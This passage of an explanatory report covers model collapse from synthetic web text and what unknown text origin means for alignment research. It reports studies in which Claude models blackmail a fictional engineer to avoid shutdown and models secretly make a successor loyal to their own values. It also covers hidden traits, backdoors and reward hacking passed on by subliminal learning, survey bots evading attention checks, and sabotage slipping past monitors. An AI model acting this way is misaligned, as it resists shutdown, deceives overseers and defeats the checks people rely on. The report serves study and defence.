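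| Generation | Replace | Replace with ever more synthetic data | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Keeping the original data matters, and more synthetic data doesn't make up for losing it. In image models, however, accumulating data only slowed the decline, and faces generated by later models lost details such as glasses.

### When more data stops helping

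Bounded error is a low standard for a company that spends more on each model and expects it to improve. In the table's last row, the hundredth model has 100 times as much data as the first but makes larger errors. With the same amount of data, all of it real, the hundredth model's error would have been about 1% of the first model's.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, concentrate on this lost improvement. They also study linear regression, but with a fixed share $p$ of the training data coming from a synthetic source that is systematically wrong by an amount $c^2$. With $n$ examples in total, the error is roughly

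$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2.$$

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. Suppose $\sigma^2 = 1$, $d = 100$, $c^2 = 1$ and a tenth of the data is synthetic. With 10,000 examples, the error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. With a million examples, it is about 0.01. The hundredfold increase in data roughly halves the error, whereas with clean data it would cut the error by 99%.

Dohmatob and colleagues warn that even 1% synthetic data can cause this kind of collapse. Their formula supports this, but at 1% the lower limit on the error is just $c^2/10{,}000$, which matters only when every other source of error is tiny. The limit also falls if newer models write text that is closer to the truth. When the researchers trained GPT-2 models on a mixture of original and synthetic children's stories, moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed improvement. They expected the improvement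 to stop eventually but hadn't yet seen that happen.

The results of Gerstgrasser and Dohmatob are compatible, because Gerstgrasser's concerns whether errors grow without limit and Dohmatob's concerns whether more data keeps reducing them. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found that 28 papers used eight definitions of model collapse, and that some of the definitions conflict. For example, one team trained an image model whose error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising. (Schaeffer also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper.) Researchers still had no general definition of collapse in December 2025, according to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*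 (2025).

### Which assumptions fit the web

Training each model only on its predecessor's output is the least realistic assumption, since old pages and archives remain available. Assuming that text accumulates is closer to what happens. Gerstgrasser's version overstates the risk by leaving out the new text people keep writing, but understates it by training every model on everything, when developers train on a sample of what they have collected. Schaeffer and colleagues report that errors seem to level off under sampling too, but that nobody had proved it. When Drayson and colleagues limited the size of the training set, including output from older generations of models made no significant difference.

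The web also differs from all these experiments in ways that probably help. Its synthetic text comes from many models, and people often choose or edit what they publish. But the human share of available text is falling. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that enough human data can prevent collapse, but small fixed shares don't seem to be enough. The minor damage in Shumailov's experiment with 10% real data is therefore only mildly reassuring, since the experiment covered only nine generations.

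Scale is another weakness of the evidence. The children's stories that Gerstgrasser and colleagues used contain 470 million tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion, about 32,000 times as many. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories, so the "real" data was itself synthetic. The "real" stories in Dohmatob's experiment also came from a model, Mixtral. New commercial models have kept improving while AI text has spread across the web, which counts against a sudden collapse. This improvement doesn't show that the AI text did no harm, because developers filter their data and might have made better models with a cleaner web.

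Schaeffer and colleagues expect future models to lose some rare content, though they can't say how much or how fast, and they consider a catastrophic rise in error unlikely. That seems the most reasonable forecast. Using a simple model of repeated sampling, they also calculate that total collapse could take trillions of generations because real datasets are so large. But size doesn't protect content that appears only once. A fact that appears once in a dataset has a 37% chance of being missing from a random resample of the same size, whether the dataset holds a thousand items or a quadrillion. The harm could fall mainly on small languages, minority groups and obscure subjects, and average test scores might hardly change.

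### How much of the web is synthetic

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed estimate of how much of the web contains AI-written text, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies much of the web and supplies a lot of the text used to train models. Among pages with enough text to analyse, the share containing AI-generated or AI-edited text rose from close to zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

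| Pages | Estimated share with AI text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most widely linked sites | 11.6% |
| Least linked sites | 27.5% |

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found signs of AI authorship in 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. That is about a third of the other study's figure for English, even though both teams used the same archive and the same open detector from Pangram.

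Part of the gap comes from how the two studies handled detector errors. Pew Research Center reported the share of pages flagged, using a cut-off that also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues used a cut-off that flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, then corrected for both false flags and missed AI text. On one benchmark, their cut-off caught 72% of fully synthetic English text. If Pew's detector caught the same proportion, its 10% would imply a true share of about 13%, still far below 32.8%. Pew's stricter cut-off probably missed more AI text than that, and Visokay's team left out pages with very little text. For now, a tenth to a third is a fair range for English pages.

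The correction depends on knowing what the detector outputs for human-written web pages. Visokay and colleagues treated 30 snapshots from before 2022 as almost entirely human-written. To check this, they ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of those pages, and it flagged two. The correction is much less reliable for other languages, where the open detector caught only 36% of the synthetic text in a benchmark that used models from around 2023.

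AI text is more common on new pages than across the web as a whole. Pew found signs of it in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10–15% of pages carry a date. According to Visokay and colleagues, the marketing firm Graphite found that the AI share of new English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. Even with a stable share among new articles, the share across the whole web can keep rising as new pages gradually outnumber old ones.

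If detectors failed permanently, developers would eventually be unable to tell which web pages were AI-written or how many were. The AI-written share of a model's training data can also differ from the share on the web, depending on how developers filter the pages and what other data they add.

### Ways to protect training data

Developers have several ways to limit the damage, and most of them don't require identifying AI text:

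| Remedy | Needs to identify AI text? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering with a detector | Yes | Fails when detectors do |
| Archives from before late 2022 | No | Contain nothing newer |
| Licensed human writing | No, if writers keep their promise | Writers may use AI secretly |
| Supervised human writing | No | Very expensive |
| Selecting for quality | No | Can discard unusual text |
| Checking answers | No | Works only where a reliable check exists |

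Drayson and colleagues used a working detector to select training text. Their method weights each text by its estimated likelihood of being human, then draws the training set at random according to those weights. With GPT-2 and SmolLM2, this prevented the decline they saw when they trained on everything. When half of the available text was human, the method also beat training on the human half alone. That may partly reflect extra training, since the method drew one and a half times as many texts as the pool contained. The models were also small, and the detector's accuracy fell from 95% to 86% on subjects and a model it wasn't trained on.

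An imperfect filter can still be useful, because in Dohmatob's formula the damage grows with the square of the synthetic share. Removing 90% of the synthetic text from a collection that is 24% synthetic would leave a share of about 3% and reduce the lower limit on the error roughly sixtyfold. But if the detector could no longer separate synthetic text from human text, Drayson's method would give every text about the same weight and become random sampling. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on finding synthetic text in training data, notes that earlier studies of collapse don't explain how a developer should judge an unlabelled collection.

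Old archives avoid the problem because their date is enough to show that people wrote the text. Common Crawl has copied the web since 2008, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading companies already hold data of this kind. Shumailov and colleagues see a "first mover advantage" for whoever collected it early. The date that matters is when the archive copied the page, since a site's owner can put any date on it. Mixing equal amounts of old text and a new crawl that is 24% synthetic would halve the synthetic share and cut the damage in Dohmatob's formula to a quarter. But a model can't learn about anything that happened after 2022 from the old text, which will be less useful every year.

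New human writing could fill that gap. A company can license text from publishers, but a licence doesn't show whether a person wrote it. Russell and colleagues found signs of AI in 9% of American newspaper articles. Supervising writers as they work would provide better evidence, but at $20 an hour and 500 words an hour, a billion words would cost $40 million and a trillion $40 billion. A company could afford enough supervised writing to test its models and cover a few neglected subjects, but not enough to replace the web.

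Developers can cheaply select text for quality without knowing its origin, but doing so can speed up the loss of rare content. If a reviewer in the height example discards every imaginary person more than two standard deviations from the mean, the variance falls by about 23% per generation and halves in about three generations. Choosing pages from widely linked sites would more than halve the synthetic share compared with the least linked sites, but it would also discard pages from local organisations and small businesses. Visokay's examples from the least linked sites include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Zurich city council. A developer who wants to keep rare knowledge has to select for accuracy without also selecting for typical prose, which is hard to automate.

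Checking answers avoids much of this problem where a reliable check exists. A program can test code or verify a mathematical proof, whoever wrote it. No comparable check exists for a memoir or an opinion.

### Training on synthetic text deliberately

Many developers train on synthetic text on purpose, which suggests that it doesn't always ruin models. They do so partly because the supply of unused training data is shrinking, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes. Synthetic text is also cheap, and developers can generate exactly what a model needs, such as worked solutions to problems it often gets wrong. A large model can also write training text for a smaller one.

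A check on the output can make a model better than the one that wrote the data. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of maths problem 30% of the time. If it tries each problem eight times, at least one attempt is correct with probability

$$1 - 0.7^8 \approx 94\%.$$

A developer who keeps only the correct solutions can train the next model on right answers to nearly all the problems. Checking the solutions adds information the first model didn't have, whereas in the height example each generation learned only from the previous one's guesses.

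Deliberate use also gives the developer control. It knows which texts are synthetic because it generated them, so it doesn't need a detector. It can limit their share, keep human text in the mixture and throw out a batch that makes the model worse. When synthetic text gets in through web data, the developer doesn't know which model wrote a page, what the prompt was or whether anyone checked the result.

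Training on synthetic data has limits even when its use is controlled. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which repeated training on purely synthetic data brought smaller and smaller gains and eventually made models worse. It also reports that relying on a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile, and that small models taught by larger ones often lack rare knowledge. The standard remedy it gives is to keep human data in the mixture.

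Data that a developer buys as human-written can also be contaminated. If the developer pays people to write example answers and some of them paste in answers from another company's chatbot, it will count that synthetic text as human, and its own model may pick up the chatbot's behaviour along with its facts.

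## What unknown origin means for alignment research

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Developers do much of this by training models on text. When they are teaching a model how to behave, the content of a text appears to matter far more than whether a person or an AI wrote it. Origin matters more when developers train one model on another's output, and it matters most when researchers need to know what people think.

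### What models learn from text about AI

Much science fiction and research on AI risk on the web describes AI systems that lie, seize power or refuse to shut down. Some researchers worry that a model trained on such text will behave the same way once its prompt identifies it as an AI assistant. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove about 9% of the text, targeting documents about AI and about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

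Each model then chose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one, the model designs its successor and can either follow the developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like some of the scenarios but not others. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
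|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same further training in being helpful and safe. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time in the covered scenarios, compared with 9% for the model given good examples. Oddly, the model given bad examples now did better than the ordinary one, although adding bad examples only late in training left a lasting increase in bad actions.

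None of this required anyone to identify AI-written text. The blocklist works by topic, so it removes both novels and chatbot-written articles on a blocked topic. Models also wrote the documents that helped most, so a developer who kept only human writing would have kept the stories about computers that kill people and discarded those documents.

The evidence is limited because the models were far less capable than frontier models, the scenarios offered only two options, and Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run for each kind of text.

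Anthropic found something similar in its own, more capable models. In tests, older Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the models treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and drew on what they had learned about fictional AIs (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. The team trained a model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act) and synthetic stories about admirable AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail.

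In their other experiments, an "AI-written" label would have been little help in judging the value of a text. They had Claude write advice for users facing ethical dilemmas, then rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. Training on the rewritten answers left a misbehaviour rate of about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting. Claude wrote both sets, so even a perfect detector would have given them the same label.

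### Traits that a reader can't see

Filtering by topic works only if the topic is visible. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model's output can pass on a trait without any visible sign of it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tell a "teacher" model "You love owls" and then have it continue short lists of numbers, such as 192, 437, 362. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format, and train a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the rest. The training data doesn't include the instruction, but the trained student often names the owl as its favourite animal.

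The effect can be large. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with politicians. One student answered "Donald Trump" about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers. But Ministral, a model from another company, showed almost no effect. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones, and its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

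Cloud and colleagues offered a theoretical reason, which depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose training on owls has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $d$. On any prompt, this changes the output by about $Jd$, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive the output is to each weight. The student starts from the original weights and learns to copy the teacher's output. If training reduces the squared difference between the two outputs, the student's first small step is

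$$s = \eta J^{\mathsf T} J d,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is then

$$d \cdot s = \eta\,|Jd|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher whenever the teacher's change affects the output. This holds even if the prompts are only about numbers. The student may pick up some of the preference for owls, though the formula doesn't determine how much. If the student had started from different weights, the same change $d$ could have an unrelated effect. The argument also covers a teacher changed by training, but it applies to the owl experiment only if the instruction acts much like a small change in weights.

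Cloud's team found no transfer between models that had started from different weights. Later work suggests that some transfer can still occur, though it is much weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students on numbers from biased teachers and compared them with control students. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of students named the target animal more readily than any control did, and the typical gain over a student's matched control was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in starting weights and in the order of their training data, only 19% of students exceeded every control, and the typical gain was 0.8 points.

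Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a model through a small add-on. Feng and colleagues found that the add-on strengthens the effect a great deal. After training on the same numbers from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, while one trained by adjusting all its weights did so 3% of the time. But with far more data, students without an add-on also picked up the preference, which wouldn't happen if the effect were an artifact of LoRA.

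A fondness for owls is harmless, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students also picked up a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) and a tendency to hack in a simulated task. These results were sensitive to the exact set-up. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed more generally that training data can pass a safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

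A perfect detector would let a developer discard all synthetic text, but the human-written text that remained could still carry a model's trait if the model had chosen which examples to keep. Feng and colleagues also studied a method in which the teacher writes nothing. The method scores each pair of answers in an existing dataset by how much an instruction such as "You love owls" shifts the teacher towards the better answer, then keeps the highest-scoring pairs. Students trained on those pairs can acquire the bias.

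### From number lists to the web

These experiments probably overstate the risk from ordinary web pages. In the laboratory, one teacher with one bias supplies all the data, and the student usually shares the teacher's base model. Web text comes from many models with different instructions, mixed with human writing. A new model trained from scratch also starts from random weights, so it doesn't share a starting point with whatever wrote the pages. Tang and colleagues found that number lists passed on little between models that were still early in training.

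There are reasons for caution. Feng and colleagues found that more distinct examples strengthened the transfer, and the web contains an enormous number of them. If one popular chatbot wrote much of the synthetic text, its traits wouldn't average out. The signal can also be simple. When Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, students from one family of models still acquired 40–92% of the preference. But none of these studies trained a model on mixed web text, so the size of the risk there is unknown.

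The danger is greater in the later stages of training, when a developer adjusts a copy of its base model using output from a closely related model. The developer usually knows where that text came from, unless a paid writer secretly pastes in answers from the developer's own chatbot. A good detector can catch some of this today, but developers would lose that check if detection permanently failed.

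### Human judgments that people didn't make

Researchers noticed early that paid online workers were using chatbots. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*). Using keystroke records and a detector trained for this one task, they estimated that workers had used a language model for 33–46% of the summaries. There were only 46 summaries, and a chatbot could easily do the task, so the figure doesn't apply to online work in general.

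*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, that answers surveys as if it were a person. It gave answers that fit an invented age, income and education, kept track of its earlier answers, and typed with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch careless participants. It could also infer a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it.

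In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing one survey is much easier than going undetected on a platform that tracks each account over time. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is fair. They also distinguish programs that answer alone from people who get help with some answers.

The best measurement so far supports them in part. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that many agents but few people failed. Of the in-person participants, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6% of participants on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk.

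The five tests check for odd typing, superhuman knowledge and obedience to instructions in invisible text, so most of them could still work after detectors that rely on wording have failed. One agent, whose designer knew the tests, evaded all those it attempted. Each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid only $1, but cheaper models could make such evasion profitable.

The tests may miss people who use a chatbot for only part of a survey, and such people seem much more common than autonomous agents. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34% of participants admitted using AI for open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study, also on Prolific, in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have been pasting their own notes.

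Alignment researchers depend on such workers for preference data. A developer shows people two answers, asks which is better, and trains the model to produce the kind they choose. Suppose 55% of people prefer a frank answer to a flattering one, but a chatbot picks the frank answer only 30% of the time. If workers hand 30% of the comparisons to the chatbot, the share of votes for the frank answer becomes

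$$0.7 \times 0.55 + 0.3 \times 0.30 = 47.5\%.$$

The developer would conclude that most people want flattery. Text detectors couldn't prevent this even today, because a vote contains no text to analyse.

Preference votes can also carry hidden traits. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write several number lists for each prompt and used a judge model with a favourite animal to choose between them. Training the neutral model on the judge's choices raised its preference for that animal, and training it on the reversed choices lowered it. They mainly used the judge's internal probabilities to determine its choices, so a worker who asks a chatbot which answer is better would probably pass on a weaker signal.

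Undetected AI use can also inflate human baselines, the human scores that researchers compare with a model's. If unaided people average 60% on a test and a model scores 90%, a group in which a third of participants secretly submit the model's answers will average 70%. The model's lead then looks like 20 points instead of 30.

The most worrying case is research on whether people can supervise AI. Suppose a monitoring model misses 20% of another model's attempts at sabotage, and a human reviewer independently misses 20%, so only 4% get past both. If the reviewer just asks the monitoring model, 20% get through. Researchers who believed the answers were the reviewer's own would credit the reviewer with catching the other 80%, and could wrongly conclude that human oversight works when they had tested only the model.

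### Working without a detector

Alignment researchers have several substitutes for a detector:

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logging origin at generation | Which model wrote or selected a text | Outside text, and pasted answers filed as human |
| Human text with a reliable early date | That no modern chatbot wrote it | Current events and opinions |
| Supervised data collection | That a person answered unaided | People who can't or won't take part |
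| Canary strings | Which files contain a known test | Copies without the string |
| Testing the trained model | How it acts in the situations tested | How it acts elsewhere |

A log takes little work if the developer keeps it from the start. It should record the teacher's base model, since transfer is more likely when the student shares it, and how the teacher was trained. Tang and colleagues found that two teachers with about equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on where the preference appeared in the teachers' training documents.

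People wrote the text in old archives, but training a model on it doesn't guarantee that the model will behave well, because it includes decades of stories about hostile machines. The archives also contain no information about how people want a 2026 model to behave.

Supervised collection is the most reliable source of answers that people wrote without AI help. Checking participants' identities isn't enough, since a real person can still consult a chatbot. Supervision is expensive, and people may answer sensitive questions differently when someone is watching. It therefore makes most sense for human baselines and oversight studies, where a modest number of trustworthy answers is more useful than thousands of doubtful ones.

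A canary string is a long random code that the makers of a test put in every file. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove whatever contains it. Removing it matters for alignment because a model that has learned the test might behave well only on the test. The method fails if someone posts the questions without the code or a chatbot paraphrases them. Kutasov and colleagues had a stronger safeguard, because the models in their main experiments had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail test. Developers can't rely on dates this way for later models.

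Of these methods, only testing the finished model requires no knowledge of the training data. But tests can easily miss hidden traits. Nief and colleagues trained a student to prefer wolves while its prompt described it as Qwen, its usual name. When tested with the same description, it mentioned wolves in 50% of answers about its favourite animal. Without the description, it did so in 13%, close to the 9% before training. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal, but mentioned the animal they had learned to prefer when asked for a short story.

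Developers therefore need to vary the prompts, include ordinary requests as well as direct questions, and keep some tests out of training. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios like the blackmail test, its score on that test improved, but separate audits found little improvement in its behaviour elsewhere.
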